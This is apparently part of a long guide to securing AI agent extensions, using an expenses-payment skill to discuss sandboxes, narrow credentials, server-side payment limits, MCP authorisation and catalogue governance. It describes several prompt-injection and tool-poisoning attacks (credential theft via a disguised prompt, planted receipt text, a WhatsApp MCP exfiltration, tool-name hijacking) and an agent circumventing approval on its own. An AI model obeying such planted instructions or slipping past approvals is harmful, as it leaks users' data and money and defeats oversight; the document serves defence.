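Even if the finance team follows its update rule exactly, the new version of the image library may have an undiscovered flaw. Reviewers overlook things, scanners miss some malware, and pinning the approved version keeps any faults it had. Some security engineers therefore assume that a bad extension will eventually run, and put most of their effort into limiting what it can reach and do.

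Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues for this approach. It distinguishes the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do (the *blast radius*). Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access. Training affects only what a model tends to do, so Anthropic advises companies to set hard limits around the agent first and steer the model's behaviour second.

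### The same skill in a container and on a laptop

Suppose a criminal gets harmful code into the image library that the receipt script uses. Claude's web app runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, which has no access to the user's own files. If the container also has no network access, the harmful code could do little more than falsify the totals on that session's receipts. On an employee's laptop, the same code could steal saved keys to the company's other systems.

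An agent on a laptop may also give away such keys if someone tricks its user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions. The prompt included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeat runs. The model's defences target actions that the user didn't ask for, but this request came from the user. A sandbox that hid the credentials or blocked the outside address would have prevented the theft.

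The container is safer partly because it keeps nothing between sessions and can't open a folder of receipts on the laptop, but these limits also make it less useful. Anthropic suggests basing the type of isolation on how well the user can judge the agent's actions. A programmer can usually tell what a command will do before approving it, but a head of travel can't be expected to. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, therefore runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders its user has chosen.

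### What a sandbox covers

A sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with open network access can send out any secret file it can read, and one with open file access can escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Some sandboxes cover only part of an agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts the shell commands that Claude runs, but Anthropic warns that file tools, MCP servers and hooks still run directly on the user's computer. In the expenses example, the sandbox would confine the receipt script but not a payment server on the same laptop. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine would confine both, but this is harder to enforce. An administrator can require the built-in sandbox through Claude Code's own settings, but needs separate device management software to stop employees from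 running Claude Code outside a container.

A sandbox's coverage can also change as a product develops. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the machine, leaving inside only the code that the agent executes. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer. Administrators can therefore no longer rely on the virtual machine to contain those servers.

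Sandboxes and permission checks don't protect against code that runs before they take effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this kind in Claude Code. In the simplest, a hook in a project's settings ran before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it processes those settings.

In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software held up, but the parts the company had built around it failed. Few customers could check whether the same is true of another product. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's article because sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

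### Narrow credentials

Least privilege applies to accounts as well as files. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a token with limited access for one session. An administrator can cancel that token without affecting the user's own account. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy similarly holds the real GitHub token outside the sandbox.

The payment server in the expenses example uses the finance department's credentials, which probably allow much more than paying travel claims. The server should have its own account, which can look up and pay claims but can't add a supplier or change a salary. The agent's token for the server should identify the employee who made the request and expire after a few minutes, so that a stolen copy is soon of little use. These limits don't stop the agent from misusing the token while it is valid, so the server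 also has to check each request.

### A payment ceiling outside the model

Step 4 of the expenses skill tells the agent to refer any claim above £1,000 to a manager. The agent will usually do so, but it may lose the instruction during a long session, or a sentence planted in a receipt may override it. If the payment server enforces the same limit in ordinary code, the limit applies whatever the model writes.

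| Rule on the payment server | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Pay only the bank account in the employee's payroll record | A receipt that redirects the money |
| Pay each claim number once | A second payment when the agent tries again |
| Pay no more than the employee claimed | An overpayment caused by a misread receipt |
| Above £1,000, require a manager's approval in the finance system | A large payment that nobody has checked |
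| Pay no more than £6,000 a day in total | A long run of smaller false payments |

In the original design, the agent supplied the bank account, so instructions in a hostile receipt could lead it to supply a different one. The first rule changes the tool so that the server looks up the account and the agent cannot name another. The company then needs a well-guarded process for changing employees' bank details, because an attacker will try that next.

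The daily limit is necessary because a limit per claim doesn't restrict the number of claims. If 400 claims a month average £150 each, the company pays about £3,000 per working day, so a daily limit of £6,000 leaves room for busy days. If the finance team checks payments only on Fridays, a faulty agent could wrongly pay out up to £30,000 in a week. Daily checks would reduce that to £6,000.

A company that can't change an outside firm's server could enforce such rules in a hook or a gateway in front of the server. The rules would then apply only to requests that pass through the hook or gateway, so the server should refuse all others.

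### What people approve and what then happens

Most agents ask users before taking a risky action, but users can permit more than they realise. When users approve a skill's installation, they don't learn which commands it will run. In Claude Code, a skill can register hooks when someone invokes it, and these keep running for the rest of the session, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. In Cato Networks' ransomware demonstration, a single approval covered everything the skill did afterwards.

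Asking users to approve every action doesn't solve the problem, because people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but a controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and, partway through, replace the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

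The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than employees would. But even if employees were three times as careful, they would still approve more than half of commands like the 1,053 in the test. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was promoting *auto mode*, in which a classifier (a model that judges each action) replaces most prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

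Auto mode also did better than manual approval in real use, although the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users generally chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study and, in another Anthropic test, about 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted, so it isn't a hard limit. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

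People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will have been matters of taste, but they show that the users were reading the plans.

The expenses tool should require a manager's approval only for claims above £1,000. If these make up 5% of claims, there will be about 20 a month, few enough to read properly. The approval screen should take the amount, bank account and receipts directly from the finance system, because a misled agent could write a misleading summary.

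### What the `allowed-tools` field enforces

In Claude Code, a skill's `allowed-tools` setting approves the listed tools in advance but doesn't limit the skill to them. According to the Agent Skills specification, the listed tools are likewise "pre-approved to run", though support varies between clients.

Claude Code applies the field even when an automated run starts in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. Since version 2.1.282, organisations have been able to make Claude Code ignore the field in personal and project skills, so that only the organisation's permission rules count.

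Docker's *Skills* describes nearly the opposite behaviour in Docker Agent, but only for skills that run in a separate sub-agent. For those skills, `allowed-tools` hides every inherited tool that isn't on the list. They can also name extra sets of tools, which the list doesn't restrict. A reviewer therefore needs to know which client will run a skill, and how, to tell whether its `allowed-tools` line grants or removes access.

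Claude Code's `disallowed-tools` field removes tools, but the safeguard is fragile. The restriction ends when the user sends another message. Claude Code also ignores misspelled field names without reporting an error, and if it can't parse the frontmatter, it loads the skill with no fields set. A missing hyphen could therefore leave the payment tool available. A deny rule in the organisation's managed settings is safer because it applies to every skill and doesn't depend on the skill's author.

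### The NSA's advice on MCP

The US National Security Agency's information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) criticises how much MCP leaves to the people who build clients and servers. Authentication is optional, and many implementations omit it. Those that do check who is calling often don't distinguish permission to read a record from permission to change or delete it. MCP also has no way to exchange role-based permissions, which set a person's access according to their job. The payment server therefore has to use the company's own systems to look up whether an employee is a clerk or a finance manager.

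The sheet finds similar weaknesses in approval and logging. A server that a user has approved can often gain new abilities without the user approving them. Many implementations log little or nothing. MCP doesn't require tokens to expire, and it doesn't prevent a repeated request from taking effect twice, so a payment server can pay the same claim again without violating the protocol.

These findings concern design and are supported by examples from security researchers. The sheet doesn't estimate how often attackers exploit the weaknesses. It also predates MCP's July 2026 revision, which removed the protocol's own sessions and therefore one opportunity for hijacking. However, authorisation is still optional, and Model Context Protocol (2026) doesn't list role-based permissions among the revision's changes.

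The NSA's main recommendations translate into specific measures for the expenses tool:

| NSA recommendation | In the expenses example |
|---|---|
| Choose servers that someone still maintains | Reject an abandoned payment connector, even if it works |
| Separate tools by the sensitivity of their data | Keep payroll tools away from a public train-times tool |
| Filter outgoing connections | Let the payment server contact only the bank and the finance system |
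| Check every value against a format and an expected range | Reject a negative amount or one above the ceiling |
| Run each tool with the least access it needs | Give the receipt script no network access |
| Sign messages and make them expire | Reject a payment request that arrives an hour late |
| Treat each tool's output as untrusted | Pass on the receipt's date, currency and total, not its other text |
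| Search the network for unknown servers | Find a test copy of the payment server that somebody left running |

Some products inspect MCP traffic between client and server, but the NSA describes these products as limited and still maturing. That is another reason to put the payment rules on the server itself.

### How MCP's authorisation rules changed

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers originally had in mind a single AI application talking to a process on the same computer. Anyone logged in to that computer could use the server. A remote server needs its own way to establish who is calling and what they may do, and each of the last three versions of the protocol has changed the rules for this.

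The June 2025 version of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2025) made servers rely on a separate authorisation server to issue access tokens, and required clients to name the server each token was for. If an agent uses both a payment server and a train-times server run by a stranger, then without this rule the stranger might obtain a token that the payment server would accept. Naming the server lets the payment server reject tokens issued for other servers, provided that it checks.

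In November 2025, the protocol added a way to request further access when a task requires it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). An agent could start with permission to view claims and request permission to pay only when it has a claim to pay. To prevent confusion between authorisation servers, the July 2026 version requires the client to check that any server named in a reply as its sender is the one it expected. The client must also never use credentials from one authorisation server with another. An optional addition lets a company manage access to MCP servers through the system that already handles its employees' logins.

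Older servers lag behind partly because nothing forces them to change. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still calls authorisation optional, so a server with no login can conform to the newest version. It recommends its rules for servers reached over the web and advises local servers not to follow them. Features that the protocol is phasing out keep working for at least twelve months, and the NSA notes that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers. WorkOS (2026), which sells login services, reports that developers still widely omit the June 2025 requirement to name a token's intended server, as well as the matching check on the server, though this is the vendor's impression rather than a measured share.

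A company can test a payment server directly instead of relying on the version number the server reports. The company can send one request without a token, one with an expired token and one with a token issued for another server. If the server accepts any of them, it isn't ready to make payments.

### Logs that can explain a payment

When a payment turns out to be wrong, the finance team needs to know whether the cause was the employee, the policy, the receipt, the skill or the model. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact values, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. That would establish what happened but perhaps not why. Anthropic points out that after a planted instruction has misled an agent, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. A useful record must therefore also include what the agent had read:

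```
Time:       14 October 2026, 10:32
Employee:   Claimant, employee number 2207
Skill:      check-expense-claim, version 1.5
Read:       Travel policy, version 7; receipt, hash 6be1...d094
Request:    Pay claim 20418, £182.40
Decision:   Allowed, below £1,000 and daily total
Result:     Paid once, bank reference 88-3015
Trace:      4f0c...a7e2
```

The trace is an identifier that follows one request through several systems, so the team can match the agent's record with the payment server's. The July 2026 version of MCP specifies how to pass these identifiers using OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does. The company should store these records where the agent can't change them and restrict who can read them, because they show what employees spend.

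Isolation can make logging harder. Customers' security teams complained that their monitoring software couldn't see inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the boundary that contains the agent also keeps other programs out. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### The cost in usefulness

The most common objection to limits is that they prevent useful work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. If the receipt script needs an exchange rate from a bank's website, it will fail until an administrator permits the connection.

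People also switch off controls that interrupt them too often. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. 43% of active command-line users have created rules that sound narrow but allow almost any command. A moderate control that employees leave on may protect a company more than a strict one that a quarter of sessions avoid.

Limiting an agent's access can reduce interruptions. Inside the sandbox, the agent can act without asking permission because it can reach less, and Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer permission prompts after the company introduced it. Auto mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Both figures come from Anthropic and concern programming, where most of the work stays in one folder. An agent that mostly moves data between company systems will probably run into its limits more often.

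The expenses rules require little work by comparison. Reviewing 20 large claims a month, at five minutes each, would take a manager less than two hours. A less obvious drawback is that a genuine claim may be delayed if the manager is on holiday, so the company needs to name a deputy.

### Misuse of permitted actions

An agent can still misuse the access it is allowed. Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to that service, using a key to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic added a second check that rejects any request without the session's own token. Anthropic now treats approving an address as permission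 to use everything at that address, which is a good reason to keep the list of approved addresses short.

The payment ceiling has the same weakness. An employee who invents a £60 taxi receipt satisfies every rule on the server, and so does an agent that misreads a £40 receipt as £60 when the employee has claimed £60. The ceiling limits the money lost to false claims, but someone still has to check whether claims are true. If a clerk examines a random 5% of the 400 monthly claims, a single false claim has a 5% chance of being found. If 30 of the month's claims are false, the clerk has about an 80% chance of finding at least one.

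### Extensions that are harmful together

A company may approve two extensions separately and still create a risk by installing both. One might read payroll files for the finance team, and the other might send email to customers. Each works as intended, but an agent with both can send salary data outside the company if it follows a planted instruction or misunderstands a request. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 extensions make 190 pairs, before counting larger groups.

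In the best-known demonstration, which the NSA recounts, researchers connected an agent to two extensions, a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server of their own. The malicious server never contacted WhatsApp. It presented a harmless tool description at installation, then replaced it with one that led the agent to fetch the user's messages through the trusted server and expose them without the user's knowledge. The weakness was that one agent could use both servers, so reviewing the WhatsApp server more carefully would not have helped.

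The NSA reports that clients often can't tell apart tools from different servers that have the same name, so a malicious server can take over calls meant for another. If a travel-booking server offered a tool with the same name as the company's payment tool, the agent might send the details of a claim to the travel-booking server. The company can prevent this by giving every tool in its catalogue a unique name and using a client that enforces unique names.

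A single server can combine too many powers. Users of GitHub's MCP server could give it access to all their repositories, private and public. According to the NSA, this allowed malicious or compromised tools to copy private material into a public repository without the user knowing. Reading private code and publishing public code are both normal uses of GitHub, but with a narrower token for each task, no single token would have allowed both.

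A company can therefore list what each agent can read and where it can send data, instead of testing every combination, and split the work when one agent shouldn't have both kinds of access. In the expenses example, one agent could read receipts without access to payments or email, and return only the date, currency and total. A second agent could check the claim and request payment without seeing the receipt's text. Anthropic uses sub-agents to isolate untrusted material in a similar way, but warns against trusting their output more than other tool results just because it came from inside the system. The second agent, or ordinary code that checks its input, should reject a "total" that contains a sentence.

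## How organisations divide the work

Who reviews new versions, checks their hashes and splits one agent into two depends largely on where a company gets its extensions. If they come from a public marketplace, the person who installs a skill does most of this work. If they come from a vendor's directory, the vendor and the customer's administrators share it, and if they come from an internal catalogue, the company does nearly all of it.

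| | Open marketplace (ClawHub) | Vendor directory (Anthropic) | Internal catalogue (a company's library in Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | Almost anyone with a GitHub account | Developers who submit an item | Employees, if the company's owners allow it |
| Who approves | Automated audits | Anthropic | An owner, a scanner or nobody, depending on the settings |
| What software enforces | A block on skills rated malicious | Admission to the directory, plus the customer's own restrictions | Publishing rules, and which items are compulsory or hidden |
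| What is only advice | Warnings about other skills | To install only from trusted sources | Anthropic's review checklist and tests |
| Who can withdraw an item | OpenClaw | Anthropic | An owner or library manager |

"Owner" in the last column is Anthropic's term for a customer's senior administrator, not the person responsible for a particular skill.

### Open marketplaces

ClawHub's audits left more than 25,000 skills for users to judge. A programmer may be able to read a skill and decide whether to use it, but a head of travel may have to rely on its popularity. Yet at the peak of the attacks in early 2026, five of ClawHub's seven most-downloaded skills were malware, according to OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guides.

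Leaving the judgement to installers is also wasteful. If 500 companies each spend an hour reviewing the same skill, most will reach the same answer. A reviewer at the marketplace could review the skill once, although a mistake would then affect all 500 companies. The main advantage of the open arrangement is that authors can publish skills without waiting for anyone.

Withdrawing a skill also works poorly, because each marketplace controls only its own listings. Mend.io's *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile* (2026) points out that marketplaces don't share their findings, so an author blocked on one site can publish the same skill on another. Attackers also build up installs on a lightly checked site, then cite the total on other sites as a sign of trust. Mend.io, which sells tools for managing outside code, would rather put the controls in each company's own repositories.

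### Vendor directories

Developers have been able to submit plugins to Anthropic's directory through a portal since 25 September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Under the directory's policy, Anthropic reviews each submission for safety, security and compatibility, and continues to review items after listing them. The developer terms, however, state that Anthropic is "not obligated to monitor" what it lists, but may test any item and remove it at any time for any reason. Customers therefore benefit from the reviews, but Anthropic does not promise that they will catch a bad plugin. Customers also need a fallback in case Anthropic removes a plugin that their staff use every day.

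The customer's administrators then decide how each plugin reaches employees. According to Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization*, an owner can hide a plugin, offer it, install it by default or make it compulsory. Employees can't switch off a compulsory plugin, and in Claude Code its hooks and MCP servers run on their computers. Anthropic advises owners to review a plugin's hooks before making it compulsory, since a mistake would reach every employee.

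Customers on Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for larger organisations, can also vary these settings by group. If an employee belongs to two groups with different settings, the more permissive one applies, so hiding the payment plugin from the sales group would not stop a salesperson from using it if they also belong to a group that has it. Anthropic warns that groups aren't a security boundary. To block a plugin reliably, an owner has to hide it from the whole organisation and then grant it only to the groups that need it.

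Owners can restrict which marketplaces employees may add by listing permitted sources, blocked sources, or both. Claude doesn't recheck marketplaces that employees added earlier, and it doesn't apply the lists to plugin files that employees upload. A company that introduces a list therefore has to check which marketplaces and plugins employees have already added.

Other vendors offer some of the same controls. GitHub's plugin-only setting for Copilot also restricts how employees add extensions. Glean, which sells an AI assistant for searching company information, shows administrators the scan results for uploaded and third-party skills, but doesn't scan its own skills. It also lets administrators try a skill with a small group first. Langdock, which sells a shared AI workspace, shows each shared skill's owner, files, instructions and compliance risk in one place.

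### Internal catalogues

In Claude, a company's own library can have one of three publishing policies. Under "Requires review", an owner must approve each item and every later version. Under "Open", employees publish without an owner's approval. Under "Off", only owners can add items. The default depends on the plan, according to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*:

| Customer | Default policy | Who or what checks a new skill |
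|---|---|---|
| Team plan, for smaller organisations | Open | Nobody |
| Enterprise plan with scanning on | Open | The scanner |
| Enterprise plan with scanning off | Requires review | An owner |

Scanning has been on by default for many Enterprise customers since October, so if a company changes nothing, a scanner will often determine what is admitted. Customers who had already chosen a policy keep it, and some older sharing settings lead to a different default. Relying on a scanner for this decision is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own guide for companies, which says that scanning "complements, but doesn't replace" a human review. A company that wants to follow this advice has to select "Requires review" itself.

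When an owner does review a submission, the arrangement is good. The reviewer sees every file, the scan result, the changes since the last version and any likely duplicates. The author can keep editing a private copy, but the company gets only the version the owner approved. If the author leaves, the published skill stays in the library.

An owner's own skills skip the review, so the same person can write a skill and publish it to everyone. Anthropic's guide says authors should not review their own skills, but the software doesn't enforce this for owners. The company therefore needs a rule that a second owner reads the files before publication.

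Employees can also share a skill directly with named colleagues. This is usually on by default and no owner has to approve it, so half the finance department could be using an expenses skill that nobody has reviewed. When the author saves a new version, every recipient gets it automatically the next time they use the skill. Administrators can see the skill's name and who has it, but Anthropic doesn't let them open the files.

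### Three ways to run a catalogue

A company has to decide how freely its employees may build and share skills. Anthropic's *Governing customizations*, a lesson for administrators, describes three approaches. In the first, anyone may build a skill, but somebody reviews it before it reaches the whole organisation. In the second, a central team builds and checks everything. In the third, employees build and share freely and rely on each other to notice problems.

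The lesson recommends the central approach for companies that already have a team to run it, though it says skills will spread more slowly. It tells these companies to switch off sharing and publishing, which gives the central team control over what the company distributes. Employees can still create or upload skills for their own use, outside that team's control, unless an owner also turns off "User-created skills".

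The first approach suits the expenses example better. The head of travel can try out a skill on old claims, and she needs a reviewer only when she wants others to use it. The company should still turn off direct sharing in the finance department, where an unreviewed skill could affect payments. Pluto, the apparently fictional financial firm in the lesson, makes a similar exception. Most of its groups can share skills internally, but the payments group can share nothing until a reviewer approves it. Pluto relies on its reviewer and a written policy to enforce this, although the product can switch off sharing for one group.

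Reviewing everything in advance can also be premature. If the head of travel abandons two out of three skills after trying them, reviewing them all before the trial wastes two-thirds of the reviewer's time. This is a good reason to allow private experiments, as long as the agent cannot access real payments during them.

### The criticism of Enterprise-only scanning

In November 2026, Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) accused Anthropic of selling the risk of extensions to every company and protection only to large ones. The article carries no reply from Anthropic. Its main claims hold up unevenly against Anthropic's documentation:

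| Claim | What Anthropic's documentation shows |
|---|---|
| Only Enterprise customers get the malware scan | Correct for skills and plugins that customers upload. Anthropic separately reviews submissions to its public directory. |
| Team customers got a marketplace in February, but scanning came in August and only for Enterprise | Correct. The marketplace opened to both plans on 24 February, and scanning began as a beta on 6 August. |
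| Team administrators can't see the files of skills that employees create | Correct, but the same is true on Enterprise. On either plan, a reviewer can see every file once an employee submits a skill for review. |
| Team customers can enforce only an off switch | Wrong. They can also require review, hide plugins, make them compulsory and restrict marketplaces. |
| Without audit logs, Team customers can't check which skill ran | The sharing log that Anthropic describes wouldn't be enough. It records who shared a skill with whom, but not the skill's contents. |

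The claim about the off switch also conflicts with the article's own advice that small companies should limit marketplaces and stop skills from running shell commands. The central complaint is still fair, because by default an employee of a Team customer can publish a skill to the whole company without a scan or a review. Colleagues have to choose to install it, but they may reasonably assume that somebody has checked the skills in the company's library.

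Novaknown reports that the Enterprise plan has a minimum of 20 seats, so a ten-person company would have to pay for ten seats it doesn't need. It compares this with Microsoft's marketplace for the code editor VS Code, where Microsoft scans and signs every extension and removes bad ones from users' computers for free. A page of instructions is harder to judge than a conventional program like these extensions, but that doesn't explain why the check should depend on the customer's plan.

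Cost is not an obvious explanation either. At 55 US cents per skill, the highest price in the independent scanner tests, scanning 20 new skills a month would cost $11. Anthropic's costs may differ, and it may have wanted to try a beta feature on fewer customers first. A small company that can't get the scan should set publishing to "Requires review", which adds no charge but takes up a reviewer's time.

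Anthropic doesn't scan skills that developers upload through its programming interface, even on the Enterprise plan. A company that built its expenses agent this way would have to rely on its own review.

### What companies report about their own practice

There is little evidence about what companies actually do. Mend.io cites a Cisco survey in which 83% of organisations planned to deploy agents, but only 29% felt ready to do so securely. The second figure measures confidence rather than practice, since a company could feel ready without having a list of its skills, or feel unready because it has looked closely. There seem to be no published figures on how many companies keep such a list, or how many of the skills their staff use are on it.

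A few companies, including Workloft and Microsoft, have described their own process. These accounts show that both a small firm and a very large one can do the work. But companies that have a process are more likely to publish an account, so we can learn little from these accounts about other companies.

### OWASP's list of ten risks

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* is an attempt to give companies a common checklist. OWASP published version 1.0 on 17 August 2026, according to Mend.io, but the titles and ratings below come from the March draft.

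| Risk | Severity | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Malicious skills | Critical | Signing and scanning |
| 2. Supply chain compromise | Critical | Public logs and provenance |
| 3. Over-privileged skills | High | Least privilege |
| 4. Insecure metadata, such as a false name or description | High | Checks on the skill's declared details |
| 5. Unsafe deserialization, in which software runs code hidden in a data file | High | Safer file-reading software |
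| 6. Weak isolation | High | Containers |
| 7. Update drift | Medium | Pinning and hash checks |
| 8. Poor scanning | Medium | Several kinds of scanner |
| 9. No governance | Medium | Inventories and audit logs |
| 10. Cross-platform reuse | Medium | A common skill format |

The list changed before its release. Mend.io describes the new fifth risk in version 1.0 as outside instructions, such as those on the web page that AIR changed after its skill had passed review. The new entry is sensible, because pinning a skill doesn't stop such pages from changing.

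Mend.io argues that nine of the ten risks are supply chain problems that the software industry has already solved. Familiar remedies do exist, but "solved" is too strong. The attackers in Mandiant's September case poisoned a company's package even though the industry had known about such attacks for years.

The ninth risk concerns how organisations divide the work. As evidence, OWASP's summary cites 53,000 exposed copies of OpenClaw that companies' security teams could not see. OWASP's own timeline, however, lists two separate findings. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, found more than 135,000 copies exposed to the internet and linked over 53,000 of them to earlier breaches. The antivirus company Bitdefender found employees running OpenClaw on work computers without their security teams' knowledge. The summary seems to have merged the two. Both findings concern unmanaged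 agents rather than unmanaged skills, so they support the entry only indirectly.

The "medium" rating is defensible because a missing inventory harms nobody by itself. But it can make every other failure worse, because a company can't repair or remove skills it doesn't know it has.

### What an inventory should record

Mend.io would extend the register that Anthropic recommends to include a hash of each skill, the person who installed it and the result of its last scan. Mend.io also recommends checking which outside services employees have connected to their accounts, because a search of company laptops won't find skills installed in a web-based assistant.

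The expenses skill already has a record of its source and versions. The rest of its entry might look like this:

```
Extension:    check-expense-claim, version 1.5
Purpose:      Check travel claims and request payment
Owner:        Finance systems manager (deputy: IT manager)
Author:       Head of travel
Reviewers:    Security engineer; accounts supervisor
Users:        All employees
Tests:        80 of 80 runs passed, 6 October 2026
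Model:        Claude Opus 5.5
Approved:     7 October 2026
Next review:  7 April 2027
Copies:       Claude library; finance extensions repository
Emergency:    Duty finance manager can stop payments
```

The "Copies" line is easy to forget. Removing a skill from one place leaves any other copies intact, and the company may not discover them until an agent uses one.

Organisations also need to check catalogue entries against actual use. Claude's inventory shows how many people used each item in the previous 30 days. If the catalogue lists ten skills but employees use 25, at least 15 are missing from the catalogue. Unused skills are worth removing too, because somebody still has to update them.

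### Official guidance and whether it binds anyone

*Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* is the broadest official guidance on the subject. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends that companies keep a registry of outside components, allow only approved tools and versions, and name who is responsible for the risks. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

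The guidance also divides the work by role. Advice on vetting outside components is mainly for developers and vendors, while advice on governance and deployment is for vendors and the organisations that run agents. This division is useful, but many companies have more than one role. The finance team, for example, runs an agent that somebody else developed, but the team became a developer when it wrote the receipt script.

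The Australian Signals Directorate, which wrote the guidance with the other agencies, says organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This is much stricter than common practice, and paying expenses probably doesn't qualify. Yet the same guidance explains how to require human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for them. A company that adds the payment tool should treat doing so as a departure from the advice and record who accepted the risk.

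In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST and two other US agencies, the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document uses "super intelligence agents" for what most people call AI agents. Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them.

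The practices concern *control incidents*, in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's rules or security measures. NIST gives unauthorised financial transactions as an example. The expenses agent would cause a control incident if it found a way around the manager's approval by itself, but not if a sentence planted in a receipt led it to do so, because NIST treats the attacker's text as an instruction. The second case would still be a security incident, and the company would need to stop the payments in both.

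None of this guidance is binding. The journalist Johnson (2026) calls the October practices voluntary in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, and the May guidance and OWASP's list are also only recommendations. A company can make any of them binding on its suppliers by writing them into a contract. Otherwise, the enforceable rules are the company's ordinary legal duties, its agreements with vendors and whatever its software blocks.

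Voluntary practices also give outsiders little protection. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October document leaves victims exposed. The document recommends that organisations coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but it alone doesn't enable an outsider to make a company do either.

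### Two approval routes for the expenses example

The travel policy and the payment tool need different routes, even though the same agent uses both:

| | Travel policy | Expenses skill and payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of travel | Finance systems manager |
| Reviewer | Finance director, for content and audience | Accounts supervisor for the rules, and a security engineer for code and access |
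| Tests | Questions with known answers, including one about an old limit | Evaluation suite, script tests and payment-server tests |
| Record | Version, dates, readers and permitted AI uses | Catalogue entry, hashes, dependencies and test results |
| Renewal | Every year, and whenever the rules change | Every six months, and after any change to the skill, model, client, server or policy |
| Withdrawal | Head of travel removes the old text from the library and search index | Duty finance manager stops payments, then an owner withdraws the skill |

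The head of travel wrote the skill, so she can't be one of its reviewers. A five-person company may also have no security engineer. It could pay an outside specialist to review the payment tool once, and again after major changes, and have a colleague read smaller edits. If it can't afford that, it should leave the payment step to a person.

Suppose the company raises its hotel limit from £180 to £190. The head of travel drafts version 8 of the policy, and the finance director approves it. Nobody needs to edit the skill, because it tells the agent to open the current policy. But the finance systems manager has to update one of the tests, since a £195 room is now £5 over the limit instead of £15. If the agent still reports £15 after the change, it is probably reading the old policy.

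The payment tool rightly takes longer to approve than a new hotel limit, since a security engineer might need two days to check the server's account, payment rules and logs. The company can avoid that delay in routine work by storing limits in the policy, where the finance director can change them, and keeping the skill's procedure stable. The £1,000 approval threshold is an exception because the payment server enforces it, so changing it requires the second route.

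### Responding to a bad extension

Suppose version 1.6 of the skill, released on a Monday morning, contains a badly worded sentence that makes the agent accept card statements as receipts. A clerk notices on Wednesday evening. At about 20 claims a day and £150 a claim, the agent may have handled 60 claims worth £9,000 by then. No alarm went off because the agent never reached the daily payment limit.

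The duty finance manager should stop payments at the server before anyone investigates. Asking the agent to stop, or removing the skill from one library, could leave another copy running. While payments are stopped, employees can still submit claims and clerks can check them by hand.

The team should then save the evidence by copying version 1.6 and the relevant logs before an owner removes anything. According to Anthropic, removing a skill from the company's library in Claude permanently deletes every version. Tightening the publishing policy doesn't remove items that employees have already published.

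Once the evidence is safe, an owner can republish version 1.5 from the company's repository. Everyone who uses the skill from the library gets the approved version automatically. The team must separately find copies that employees shared directly, saved on laptops or uploaded through the programming interface. Anthropic doesn't provide usage figures for that interface, so the company needs its own log of which requests included the skill.

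The payment log shows which claims the agent handled under version 1.6, and a clerk can check all 60. Some will have proper receipts anyway. For the rest, the company can ask employees for the missing receipts before it tries to recover any money. If the cause had been a malicious skill instead of a badly worded one, the company would also have to replace every credential the skill could reach and warn anyone whose data it might have taken.

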